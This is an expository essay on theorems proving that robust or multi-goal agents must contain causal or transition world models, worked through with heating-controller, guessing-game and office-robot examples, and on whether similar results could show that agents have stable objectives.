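# Theorems that robust agents must learn world models, and whether they extend to goals

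## What is inferred, and from what evidence

A robust agent is a system that keeps performing well when its surroundings or its tasks change. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. Both proofs give a procedure that computes the model from the agent's choices.

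An agent's choices depend on its goals as well as on how its environment works. This raises the question of whether a similar argument would show that a robust agent must also have a stable objective, meaning one ranking of outcomes that guides its behaviour across contexts. The answer matters for safety because a world model is equally useful for good and bad ends. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a drone that can deliver either a pizza or a bomb.

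### A heating controller

For example, a controller that starts the heater in a classroom reads a clock, a thermometer and a window sensor. The school wants the room at 19 degrees by seven in the morning without paying for more heating than that requires. The controller's *policy* is the rule that turns its readings into an action, here the hour at which it starts the heater. *Utility*, or reward, is the number that scores the result. Here, the school awards ten points if the room has reached 19 degrees at seven and subtracts one point for every hour of heating. Once on, the heater runs until seven. The score is the school's, and whether the controller itself contains anything like it is a separate question.

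If the room is at 15 degrees and the heater warms it by two degrees an hour, the best time to start is five o'clock, which scores eight. A controller that starts at four scores seven. Its *regret*, the difference between its expected score and the best achievable one, is one point. A controller that starts at six misses the target, scores minus one and has a regret of nine. Richens and Everitt use this difference. Richens and colleagues study goals that an agent either achieves or misses, so they use a proportional version, in which an agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 72% of the time.

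Now the caretaker leaves the window open, and the room warms by only one degree an hour. This is a *distribution shift*, a change from training in the process that generates the agent's situations. The best time to start heating is now three o'clock, which scores six. A controller that still starts at five scores minus two, a regret of eight, while one that responds to the window sensor by starting at three has no regret. Levine gives a more severe example, in which an ordinary thermostat is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so every drop in temperature triggers more cooling.

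Richens and Everitt work with shifts that come from an *intervention*, which sets or alters a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. If the caretaker tends to open the window on mild nights, observing an open window is evidence of a mild night, but not if somebody has forced it open. A *causal Bayesian network* is a graph of causes in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. It can be used to calculate probabilities both from observations and after interventions.

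The theorem needs only *local interventions* and random mixtures of them. A local intervention remaps the values of one variable without reference to any other, such as fixing the window open or adding three degrees to every thermometer reading. "Open the window whenever the night is mild" does not qualify, because it makes the window depend on the temperature. A rule that makes one variable depend on another is coherent only if the second is not already an effect of the first, so allowing such rules would assume part of the causal structure that the theorem is supposed to recover. Some shifts do not fit the framework naturally, such as the introduction of entirely new variables or a bias in which situations get selected.

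A *world model* is information sufficient to predict how the environment responds to actions or interventions. In the classroom example, it consists of two warming rates, one for each position of the window. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation P̂ of the environment's transition probabilities, with the error |P̂ − P| below some bound ε. Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A record of the current state ("the room is at 15 degrees") is not a world model, because it doesn't show how actions would change that state.

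### Inferring the environment, the goal or the policy

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as one part of a three-way relation between environment, goal and policy. There are known methods for inferring each of the three from the other two.

| Kind of inference | Starts from | Arrives at |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | environment and goal | policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | environment and policy | goal |
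| The new theorems | goal and policy | environment |

The classroom reduces this to one line of arithmetic. If the goal is θ degrees by hour T, and the heater warms the room by r degrees an hour from 15, the best starting hour is

s = T − (θ − 15)/r.

Planning means solving for the start time s, given the goal and the rate. With T = 7, θ = 19 and r = 2, the heater starts at five.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal from behaviour in a known environment. Suppose an observer knows that the heater warms the room by two degrees an hour (r = 2), sees it start at five, when the room is at 15 degrees, and assumes that the controller is competent. The goal could be "19 degrees by seven", but "17 by six" and "21 by eight" fit equally well. To choose among them, the observer needs a second environment, such as the same room with a heater twice as strong. The three goals would then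 require starts at six, half past five and half past six respectively. If the heater starts at six, only "19 degrees by seven" fits both observations, which give two equations for the two unknowns, temperature and deadline. This is an instance of a general result, cited by Richens and colleagues, that an observer can fully determine a reward function only from optimal behaviour in several environments.

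Suppose instead that the observer knows the goal but has never studied the room. If the controller starts heating at five to reach 19 degrees by seven, the observer can infer that the room warms by two degrees an hour. That inference depends on having the goal right. If the goal was really 17 degrees by seven, the same start implies one degree an hour, and if it was 19 by six, it implies four. Levine states that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone, because many pairings of the two produce the same behaviour.

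The theorems avoid this difficulty by taking the goal as given. Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function is known. Richens and colleagues study *goal-conditioned policies*, which receive the goal as an input, so an observer can vary the goal and watch how the action changes. They need a variety of goals for the same reason that inverse reinforcement learning needs several environments. But a policy that accepts any goal as an input need not have one of its own, and a proof that starts from known goals cannot show that the agent has one, so a theorem about objectives would need different premises.

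### Three senses of having an objective

It would also need a definite conclusion, because "the agent has an objective" can mean several things that differ greatly in strength.

In the weakest sense, an objective is *attributed* to an agent when somebody can describe the agent's behaviour as pursuing it. This is nearly always possible, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same number makes every policy optimal. Less trivially, representation theorems show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues remark that one may be able to assign a utility function and a world model even to a policy that picks its actions at random, though an agent clearly doesn't have to learn a world model to act at random.

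*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which an observer can attribute beliefs and goals to an agent. The observer first picks a set of "good" joint states of agent and environment. The agent counts as a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty region that the coupled system never leaves once inside. The observer can then assign to each internal state of the agent a belief (the states the environment might be in) and a goal (the environment states that would be acceptable), such that the beliefs update consistently with the agent's actions and inputs and always fall within the goal. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, but a doorstop has only one internal state, so its attributed belief and goal never change, and Virgo and colleagues doubt that anyone should take the description seriously. They contrast it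 with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would shift with each clue. The attribution can therefore be informative, and it rests on real patterns in the dynamics, but the goal comes from the observer's choice of the good set.

An objective is *recoverable* if it can be computed from the policy, given the environment and an assumption about how competently the policy serves the objective. The technical term is *identifiable*, which means that only one value is compatible with the data. The classroom goal became recoverable once the observer had seen both heaters, provided that the candidates are all of the form "θ degrees by hour T". Yet the controller might contain only a table with two entries, five o'clock for the old heater and six for the new one. The calculation would still yield 19 degrees by seven, even though no component of the controller represents that temperature or that deadline.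 The result is a fact about the table and probably about the person who wrote it.

An objective is *encoded* if some internal state represents it and changing that state redirects competent behaviour. Suppose a controller stores "ready by 7:00" and calculates its starting times from that. If the entry is changed to 8:00, the old heater starts at 6:00, or at 4:00 with the window open, and the new heater starts at 7:00 with the window closed. All these times are correct for the new goal, though nobody adjusted them individually. Editing a line in the table changes only one starting time, and the others are still right for 7:00. There is a precedent for this test in interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of trained networks. Richens and colleagues describe how researchers in that field find internal features that represent the state of the world, alter them, and check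 that the policy changes as if the world had changed. To test for an encoded objective, one would alter the features that represent the goal and check that the system pursues the new goal about as well as it pursued the old one.

An objective can be recoverable without being encoded, as with the table. The reverse is also possible. A controller with a stored target has an encoded objective, but an observer who has seen it run only one heater cannot yet recover it. An encoded objective also need not be stable. If the caretaker types in a new time every evening, the controller passes the editing test each day but retains no objective of its own from one week to the next.

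### From good regulators to selection theorems

Attempts to prove what a successful agent must contain long predate the recent theorems. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed such a result for control systems in general and the brain in particular. In their setup, the system produces an event s with some fixed probability, the regulator responds with an event r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Regulation is good when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which measures how scattered they are, is as small as possible.

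To prove this, suppose that for some state s of the system, the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. Shifting probability towards the more likely outcome makes the distribution more uneven and lowers its entropy. For example, a 60/40 split has 0.97 bits of entropy, and a 70/30 split has 0.88. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes. It may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this doesn't affect the result, so the simplest optimal regulator gives a single response to each s. Its responses are then a function of the system's states, which is why Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model.

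A constant function meets the definition. If the outcome is just the heater's own setting, "always off" brings the entropy to zero and so counts as a model of the weather, the window and everything else, although it carries no information about them. Richens and colleagues object to the theorem on this ground, and Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition is so permissive that it covers systems that use no internal model. The "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is also too strong, since they allow for equally successful regulators that are not models, provided they are needlessly complex. Low entropy also captures little of what it means to have a purpose, since a classroom that is reliably at five degrees is as well regulated by this measure as one that is reliably at 19.

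*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a regulator must carry a model. The regulator receives information in two stages and can keep only a summary of the first. For example, an evening attendant reads the weather forecast and leaves a note for a colleague, who sets the heating the next morning after learning whether the room is for an exam or for gymnastics. Suppose the note must be as short as possible while still permitting the best decision, and that for any two different forecasts, at least one use of the room calls for different heating. Then different forecasts need different notes, and evidence that supports the same forecast must produce the same note, so the note matches the attendant's probability distribution over the weather one to one. The result requires a variety of tasks and a limit on what the regulator may store. The storage limit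 allows a conclusion about the regulator's internal state as well as its behaviour. The theorem still assumes that the score for each use of the room is given in advance.

Later that year he generalised the approach into a research programme in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem derives something about an agent's structure from the fact that it performs well, or that a process such as evolution, training or market competition would favour it. That structure includes the agent's components, the inputs and outputs that connect them, and their relation to the underlying physical system. Such a theorem typically assumes part of the structure and derives the rest. Coherence theorems, for instance, assume a fixed menu of bets and derive that the agent behaves as if it had a utility function and a probability distribution. In the terms used above, the utility function is an attributed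 objective. Wentworth left open whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal architecture, and a proof that robust agents must have encoded objectives would have to settle part of that question.

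## Recovering a causal model from an agent that adapts to shifts

Richens and Everitt's selection theorem assumes that an agent has low regret under a wide range of shifts. An observer who knows the agent's policy under each shift can work out which variables in the environment cause which others, and with what probabilities.

In slides for a talk on the theorem, Richens and Everitt give the example of a medical assistant that learns to diagnose a disease from records of symptoms and treatment. In the records, people take painkillers when they feel ill, so painkillers are evidence of disease. But a new user takes painkillers all the time because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. An assistant that has learned only the correlation will diagnose the disease too often. One that has learned that illness leads people to take painkillers, and that a standing prescription overrides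 this, can disregard the painkillers and judge by the symptoms.

Causal knowledge would clearly help the assistant, but it may not need it. Deep learning systems exploit many regularities that a causal graph does not express, and these may often be good enough. The older theory of transportability establishes what a learner must know to apply its conclusions in a new setting, but only for learners that express all their assumptions as a causal graph. Richens and Everitt point out that inferring from this that all robust agents need causal models would be circular. Their own theorem makes no assumption about how the agent arrives at its policies.

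### The decision task

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's situation with a *causal influence diagram*, which is a causal Bayesian network with three kinds of variable. *Chance variables* make up the environment. The *decision* is the variable the agent controls, and the arrows into it come from the chance variables the agent can see. The *utility* is a number that depends only on its direct causes. The diagram has a probability table for each chance variable but none for the decision, because the agent's policy sets the decision's probabilities.

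A guessing game is about the smallest possible example. A hidden variable Y is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The agent guesses its value without seeing anything, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the diagram, Y and the guess each have an arrow to the score. The best policy is to always guess 1, which has an expected score of 0.8.

After a local intervention, the new probability of each value is the sum of the old probabilities of the values mapped to it. Setting Y to 0 maps both values to 0. Swapping the two values is also a local intervention, and it reduces the probability that Y is 1 from 0.8 to 0.2. Random mixtures make the class of shifts very large, because mixing interventions that fix every variable can produce any probability distribution over the environment. Robustness in the theorem's sense is therefore a demanding requirement. The observer can look up the policy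 that the agent adopts under each of these shifts. Richens and Everitt call this mapping from shifts to policies a *policy oracle*.

The theorems assume that the decision has no effect on any chance variable that influences the score. Most classification tasks satisfy this condition, as does guessing Y, since the guess does not change Y. The classroom heating controller violates it if the diagram includes the room's temperature at seven, because the starting hour affects that temperature, which in turn affects the score. One could redraw the diagram so that the score depends directly on the starting hour and the warming rate. But the observer must know the utility function, so they would then have to know in advance how the warming rate and the hours of heating determine the temperature, which is part of the room's physics.

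A second condition, *domain dependence*, requires the best policy to depend on the probabilities in the environment. If guessing 1 earned a point whatever the value of Y, an agent could do perfectly under every shift without knowing anything about the environment. The condition rules out any action that is best in every state of the environment, so some shift would always make the agent choose a different action.

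The observer needs a list of the chance variables as well as the utility function. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, meaning that probabilities and utilities drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero chance of producing an exception. Exceptions occur when a variable influences the outcome but never changes the expected score. For example, X might affect only Y's spread around its average, in a task where the expected score depends only on that average.

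### Reading a probability off a switching point

Suppose that somebody sets Y to 0 with probability q and leaves it alone otherwise, and that the agent knows q. The probability that Y is 1 falls to 0.8(1 − q). Guessing 1 remains the better choice as long as this is above one half, so an optimal agent switches from 1 to 0 at

q = 1 − 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.375.

An observer who does not know the figure of 0.8 can try different values of q, find where the guess changes, and solve the same equation for the unknown probability:

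P(Y = 1) = 1/(2(1 − q)) = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

The observer sees only the guesses, never Y or the score, but the calculation relies on knowing the scoring rule. If a correct guess of 1 earned two points instead of one, a switch at 0.375 would imply a probability of about 0.53.

The same method works for other utility functions. Let A be the advantage in expected score of the agent's current action over an alternative, in the environment under study. Let B be the advantage of the alternative over the current action in a second environment, where the observer has fixed every variable. Nothing in that second environment is uncertain, so the observer can calculate B from the utility function alone. If the second environment replaces the first with probability q, the two actions are equally good when (1 − q)A = qB, which gives

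A = qB/(1 − q).

In the guessing game, B is 1 and the switch comes at 0.375, so A is 0.6, the difference between being right 80% of the time and 20% of the time. Richens and Everitt use q for the weight on the original environment instead of the replacement, so in their notation the switch is at 0.625.

The method relies on each action's expected score being a linear function of q. Two straight lines cross at most once, so the better of any two actions changes at most once as q increases. If there are more than two actions, the observer uses the last switch, which is to the action that is best in the fixed environment. To locate the switch, Richens and Everitt's algorithm draws many values of q at random between 0 and 1 and counts how often the agent chooses each action. In the guessing game, the agent would guess 1 for 37.5% of the draws.

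### Recovering causes

Now add a second hidden variable, X, a cause of Y. X is 1 with probability 0.5. Y is 1 with probability 0.9 when X is 1 and 0.7 when X is 0, so the overall probability that Y is 1 is still 0.8. The observer repeats the procedure with X set first to 1 and then to 0.

| X | Guess switches at q = | Recovered probability that Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.375 | 0.8 |
| Set to 1 | 0.444 | 0.9 |
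| Set to 0 | 0.286 | 0.7 |

Because setting X moves the switching point, X must be a cause of Y. If Y caused X instead, the two could be correlated in exactly the same way, but setting X would not affect Y and the switching point would stay at 0.375. An observer with only records of X and Y could not tell these cases apart.

We can also use the table to work out how often X is 1, even though the score does not depend directly on X and the agent never sees it. If x is the probability that X is 1, then 0.9x + 0.7(1 − x) must equal 0.8. Solving for x gives (0.8 − 0.7)/(0.9 − 0.7) = 0.5.

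The general proof repeats this step, working backwards from the utility's direct causes, which the observer knows because they are the inputs to the utility function. To find the probability table of one of them, the observer fixes all the other chance variables, so that the switching point depends on a single unknown number. The observer then varies the fixed variables one at a time, and those that change this number are the variable's own direct causes. The observer then repeats the process for the causes of those causes, using the tables already recovered. If a variable has many possible values, a local intervention reduces them to two. For instance, to find the probability that the temperature is exactly zero, the observer leaves zero unchanged and maps every other temperature to a single other value.

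Some variables matter only because the agent sees them. Suppose the guesser has a sensor that reads 1 in 90% of cases where Y is 1. With probability r, the observer sets Y to 0 and forces the sensor to read 1. Otherwise the observer sets Y to 1 and leaves the sensor alone. When the sensor reads 1, the odds that Y is 1 are 0.9(1 − r) to r. An optimal guesser stops trusting that reading when the odds are even, at r = 0.474, and the observer can calculate the sensor's 90% reliability from this value of r.

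These steps require the observer to be able to hide some or all of the agent's inputs. Richens and Everitt count this as a local intervention. A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, disputes this because hiding an input changes the structure of the diagram. Forcing the input to a constant would not have the same effect, since it would also disturb any other variables the input influences. The post describes the extra power to hide inputs as fairly reasonable if the observer knows what the agent's inputs are and controls them.

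### The theorems

Theorem 1 applies to optimal agents. For almost all decision tasks that satisfy the assumptions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint probability distribution over every variable upstream of the utility. Upstream variables include those that affect the utility only through what the agent sees. The theorem does not cover variables that have no effect on the utility, because the agent's choices carry no information about them.

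Methods of causal discovery usually measure the responses of many variables to an intervention. Here, surprisingly, the observer watches only the decision, yet can learn how hidden variables affect one another and then predict the result of any intervention on them. The general procedure takes a great many queries, because for each variable the observer sets all the others to each of their possible combinations. With twenty binary variables, that is 524,288 combinations per variable. Richens and Everitt leave more efficient methods to future work.

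Theorem 2 covers agents that are only nearly optimal. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, the observer can recover an approximate model in which every probability satisfies

|P′ − P| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ is zero at zero regret and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

In the guessing game, the advantage of guessing 1 is 0.6 − 1.6q. An agent with regret of up to 0.1 may choose either guess while this advantage is between −0.1 and 0.1, so it can switch anywhere from q = 0.3125 to q = 0.4375. The observer's estimate of P(Y = 1) will then lie between about 0.73 and 0.89. In general, if regret is at most δ, the estimate lies between 0.8/(1 + δ) and 0.8/(1 − δ), so for small δ the error is at most about 0.8δ. If regret can reach 0.6, the method fails, because an agent that always guesses 0 would satisfy the bound and never switch.

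Errors can increase as the observer works back to more distant causes. The calculation for X divides by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, which multiplies any error in the numerator by five. An error of 0.08 in the overall probability of Y would change the estimate for X by 0.4, say from 0.5 to 0.9. When regret is small enough, the error still grows in proportion to it, as the theorem guarantees, but it can grow steeply if causal links are weak.

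The recovered graph may also miss weak links. For each estimate, the observer can calculate a range that must contain the true value. The observer draws an arrow from one variable to another only if the ranges for different settings do not overlap, so the graph never contains a false arrow. In the game with a regret of up to 0.1, the true value is within 10% of the estimate. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.7 give ranges of 0.81 to 0.99 and 0.63 to 0.77, so the observer draws the arrow from X to Y. Estimates of 0.82 and 0.78 would give overlapping ranges, and the observer would leave the arrow out even if X did affect Y.

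A sequel to the LessWrong post, *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, argues that the proof of Theorem 2 relies on three further assumptions that Richens and Everitt do not state. The first is that a nearly optimal agent almost always picks a definite action instead of randomising. The second is that the regret bound applies separately to each possible observation. An average bound is weaker, because an agent that sees some reading only 1% of the time can respond to it as badly as possible and lose at most 0.01 on average. The third is that imperfection only moves the switching points, whereas a real agent might switch back and forth several times. Switching back and forth is not a problem in the guessing game, because however the agent alternates between q = 0.3125 and q = 0.4375, the share of draws in which it guesses 1 stays between those two numbers, so the estimate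 stays between 0.73 and 0.89.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Given the causal model, one can calculate optimal policies under all interventions, including non-local ones, for any utility function that depends on the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, regret grows in proportion to ε. Earlier work had already proved the case where the model is exact.

Corollary 1 combines the two directions. If an agent has low regret under every local shift and its policy takes a description of the shift as an input, that policy is *informationally equivalent* to an approximate causal model, meaning that each can be computed from the other. The approximation becomes exact as regret goes to zero. This equivalence does not determine how the agent stores what it has learned.

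Theorem 3 holds for any utility function, so the recovered model reveals very little about the agent's goal. A second player who scores a point for every wrong guess would also switch at 0.375, but from 0 to 1 instead of from 1 to 0. An observer who knew how each player was scored would recover the same probability of 0.8 from both, and could use the model recovered from the first player to work out the best policy for the second. Richens and Everitt suggest that this might help explain how training on a narrow objective can produce general competence, since an agent that has to do well on one objective in many environments acquires information that would be useful for any other objective.

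The theorems also limit what training can achieve. Suppose a system learns to predict a disease from a symptom and must then cope with known shifts in either one. By Theorem 1, a method can guarantee optimal predictions under all such shifts only if its data are enough to determine whether the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease. Records of how often the two occur together are generally not enough, however many there are, so no learning algorithm can guarantee robustness from them without further assumptions. Unlabelled data from the new setting can help, because if a shift in the disease changes how common the symptom is, the disease must cause the symptom. Richens and Everitt conclude that many problems of transferring a skill to a new setting contain a hidden causal discovery problem.

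### A simulation

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, X and Y. They illustrate the setting with a doctor who decides whether to prescribe pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but each has a treatment, so it is possible to intervene on them. As treatments change the patient population, the doctor's prescribing changes too, which lets an observer infer how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

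Richens and Everitt randomly drew the probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow between X and Y in each environment. They measured regret relative to the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. When the agent's regret could be as high as 30% of that difference, the algorithm still found the correct causal structure in about 90% of environments, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The error rates appeared to grow more slowly than in proportion to regret. In a few cases, sampling error produced an estimated probability below 0 or above 1, and they replaced those results with a random guess.

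This is evidence that the extraction method works and tolerates imperfect agents, but it does not test whether trained systems learn causal models, because the simulated agents were not trained. Richens and Everitt simulated each agent by calculating the optimal policy from the true environment and then choosing between the two decisions at random whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. Random mistakes are easier to deal with than the worst case that Theorem 2 allows. In the guessing game, an agent that chose at random between q = 0.3125 and q = 0.4375 would guess 1 in about half of the draws in that range. Its total share would come to about 37.5%, so the observer would recover roughly the right answer. This might not hold for a trained system, which could be wrong in the same direction every time.

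### Known and unknown shifts

In the proof, the agent knows which shift has occurred. This assumption makes the theorem apply to more agents, because an agent that can cope with shifts without knowing what they are could also cope if it were told, by ignoring the information. Anything an agent must learn to handle known shifts is therefore also necessary for handling unknown ones. Theorem 2 also covers an agent that works out the shift from its observations and acts on its conclusion, as long as its regret stays low.

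*summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that the policy oracle is still a poor picture of an agent. Real agents learn about changes in the world through senses that are part of that world, while the oracle is given the intervention directly, from outside the causal graph. One of the paper's authors agreed in a reply that this is unnatural, but repeated the argument that coping with an unknown shift is strictly harder than coping with a known one.

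That argument is valid, but it doesn't show that any agent can meet the harder standard, and in the guessing game none can. The player sees nothing before it guesses, so if nobody tells it q, it must behave the same way whatever q is. Always guessing 1 gives a regret of 1 when Y is certain to be 0, and always guessing 0 gives a regret of 0.6 when nobody interferes. An agent can have low regret under unknown shifts only if its observations reveal enough about them.

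*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent with a causal model might handle this situation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a multi-step decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the current state. The framework treats shifts as interventions on a causal model, and the agent maintains a joint belief about the current state and the shift that has occurred. The best achievable score over a fixed number of steps is a piecewise linear and convex function of that belief, so a standard family of planning methods still applies. This extends the converse direction, from model to competent behaviour, to cases where the agent has to infer the shift.

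The theorems also require an agent to be robust to every local intervention on every variable, and a trained system is unlikely to be. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer interventions would still reveal part of the model. In the guessing game, if the agent adapts to interventions on Y but not on X, the observer can recover the overall probability of 0.8 but cannot tell whether X affects it.

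### When the decision changes the environment

The assumption that the decision does not affect the environment excludes most control problems, including ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Richens and Everitt say it mainly simplifies the proofs and expect the results to extend beyond it. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls the assumption "pretty major" but also announces a later post that relaxes one of the main assumptions "without much trouble". Another suggestion in forum discussion was to drop the assumption and accept a narrower conclusion, a causal model of only the variables upstream of the utility and not downstream of the decision.

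Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, drop the assumption for optimal agents. In their example, the decision affects X, X affects Y, and the agent scores when its decision matches Y. (They write the score as "D AND Y", but their arithmetic rewards a match.) The observer sets X to 0, finds the switching point and recovers a probability of 0.7 that Y is 0. With X set to 1, that probability is 0.1. The method works because fixing X cuts the path from the decision to Y, which leaves the original guessing game.

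Their conference paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), extends the approach to multi-step tasks, modelled as POMDPs, and to environments with several agents. It gives conditions under which an observer can recover the full causal model from one robust agent and calculate optimal policies for the other agents. The other agents need not have taken part in the extraction, so this is a practical use of the separation between model and goal.

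The algorithm in the workshop paper does not recover the probability tables of variables that the decision directly affects, and the observer has to know in advance which variables those are. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example, the observer learns how X affects Y but not how the agent's choice affects X. With a heating controller, the observer would not learn how the heater affects the room.

The gap arises because a choice reveals only a comparison between actions. Let a be the probability that X is 1 if the agent guesses 1, and b the probability that X is 1 if it guesses 0. With the probabilities in the example, guessing 1 has an expected score of 0.3 + 0.6a, and guessing 0 has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.6b. The difference is

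0.6(a + b) − 0.4,

so the switching point reveals the sum of a and b but neither one separately. In one possible environment, guessing 1 raises the probability that X is 1 from 0.5 to 0.9. In another, the probability is 0.7 whatever the agent does. The sum is 1.4 in both, and an optimal agent would make the same guesses in both under every mixture of local interventions. A second goal would tell them apart. If the agent also had to try to make X equal 1, it would prefer to guess 1 in the first environment, while in the second its choice would make no difference.

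## Recovering a transition model from an agent that pursues many goals

At the end of the guessing game, a second goal could make it possible to distinguish two environments that looked the same to an agent with only one. Richens and colleagues build a theorem on this idea by varying the goal within a fixed environment, whereas Richens and Everitt vary the environment. An observer can use the agent's responses to work out what each action does in each state, which Richens and Everitt's theorem about shifts leaves out.

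The environment is a *controlled Markov process*, a finite set of states and actions with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a) for every transition. It has no built-in reward. The agent always sees the current state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

Suppose an office robot uses a swing door that sometimes sticks. When the robot pushes the door, it gets through to the corridor with probability 0.7. Whether or not it gets through, it can always return to the front of the door. An observer who has never seen the door wants to find the 0.7 probability by giving the robot instructions and watching which action it takes first.

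### Chained goals and either-or goals

The simplest goals require the agent to reach one of a set of desirable states now, at the next step, or eventually. An agent can also be given a chain of these goals to achieve in order. "Go to the door and push, be in the corridor at the next step, then return to the door and push again" is a chain of three sub-goals, so its *depth* is three. If the agent fails any sub-goal, it fails the chain. A composite goal joins several chains with "or", so the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them.

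When a goal can be met in either of two ways, the agent must choose between them. In one example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. It should look for an engineer if the repair is difficult, and attempt the repair if engineers are hard to find. A competent robot's choice therefore shows which option is more likely to work.

The proof uses either-or goals in which both halves concern the same transition. The observer picks a number k and tells the office robot to do one of two things. It can ring its bell and then get through the door *at most* k times in ten pushes, or sound its horn and then get through *more than* k times in ten pushes. The only purpose of the bell and the horn is to commit the robot to one half of the goal before it pushes the door.

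| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Horn |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Horn |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Bell |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Bell |

An optimal robot switches from horn to bell at k = 7, which is the median number of successes in ten pushes. The median of a binomial distribution differs from its mean by at most one, and here the mean is ten times the unknown probability. The observer can therefore divide seven by ten to estimate the probability as 0.7, with an error of at most 0.1. More pushes would reduce this maximum error.

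The chances in the table depend only on the door because the goal sets no deadline for returning to it, and the robot gets back eventually, however badly it navigates. The observer never needs to see the robot push. The robot chooses between bell and horn before it has any experience of the current task, so whatever it knows about the door must already be in its policy. The observer recovers the full set of transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

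### How accurate the model has to be

Now suppose the robot has a failure rate of 0.5, so it only has to succeed half as often as the best possible policy. It can choose the worse half of a goal if that half is at least 50% as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 6 the worse half succeeds with probability 0.35 and the better half with probability 0.65, a ratio of 54%. At k = 7 the ratio is 62%, so in both cases the robot may choose either half. At k = 5 and k = 8 the ratio is 18%, and the robot has to choose the better half. So the switch can come at k = 6, 7 or 8, and the observer's estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

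The general bound, for an agent with failure rate δ on all goals of depth up to n, is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with N attempts has depth 2N + 1, counting the opening action and two sub-goals for each attempt. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.5, the bound is √(0.5/25), or about 0.14. An agent that achieves 25-attempt goals half as reliably as the best possible policy must still contain enough information to place this probability between 0.36 and 0.64.

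Halving the error takes about four times the depth. Greater depth can also offset a higher failure rate. With δ = 0.9, the bound reaches 0.14 at a depth of 251. For any failure rate below 1, the recovered model can be made arbitrarily accurate if the agent can sustain that rate on deep enough goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error is smaller than the general bound suggests and shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

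For rare transitions, the error bound can exceed the probability being estimated. At n = 51 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.028 for a transition with a probability of 0.01. An agent could therefore treat a one-in-a-hundred fault as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard of competence, which is a serious limitation if a safety engineer wants to predict that fault. For transitions that never happen, the observer recovers a probability of exactly zero, because no agent with a failure rate below 1 will bet on an impossible event.

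The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof needs only a small family of goals for each transition. An agent that is competent at these simple goals has enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal in the same environment. Richens and colleagues, like Richens and Everitt, see this as a possible explanation for abilities that agents weren't trained to have. The theorem also implies that no agent can be reliably good at long tasks in an environment whose dynamics are too hard to learn.

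The goals can be simpler still. "At most four successes in ten" covers hundreds of different orders of success and failure, and each order is a separate chain. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses goals that join only two chains, such as getting through the door three times in a row or failing once. The chances of these are 0.343 and 0.3, so an optimal robot attempts the three successes. If the observer asks for four successes in a row instead, the chance drops to 0.24 and the robot chooses the single failure. These two choices alone place the unknown probability between 0.68 and 0.72. For a fixed failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

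### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is uninformative for goals of depth one, and a second theorem from Richens and colleagues shows that no better bound is possible. If every goal requires the agent to reach a desirable state with its next action, even a policy that is optimal for all of them places no limits on any individual transition probability.

Suppose the office has two doors to the corridor, and the robot must get through one of them with a single push. It only needs to know which door is more reliable. It would choose the same door whether the two opened 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10% of the time, so its choice shows which door is more reliable but not how reliable either one is. An immediate goal like this allows only one action. Chained goals reveal more because the robot commits with one action and tests the door with another, which lets the observer compare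 a door's successes with that same door's failures.

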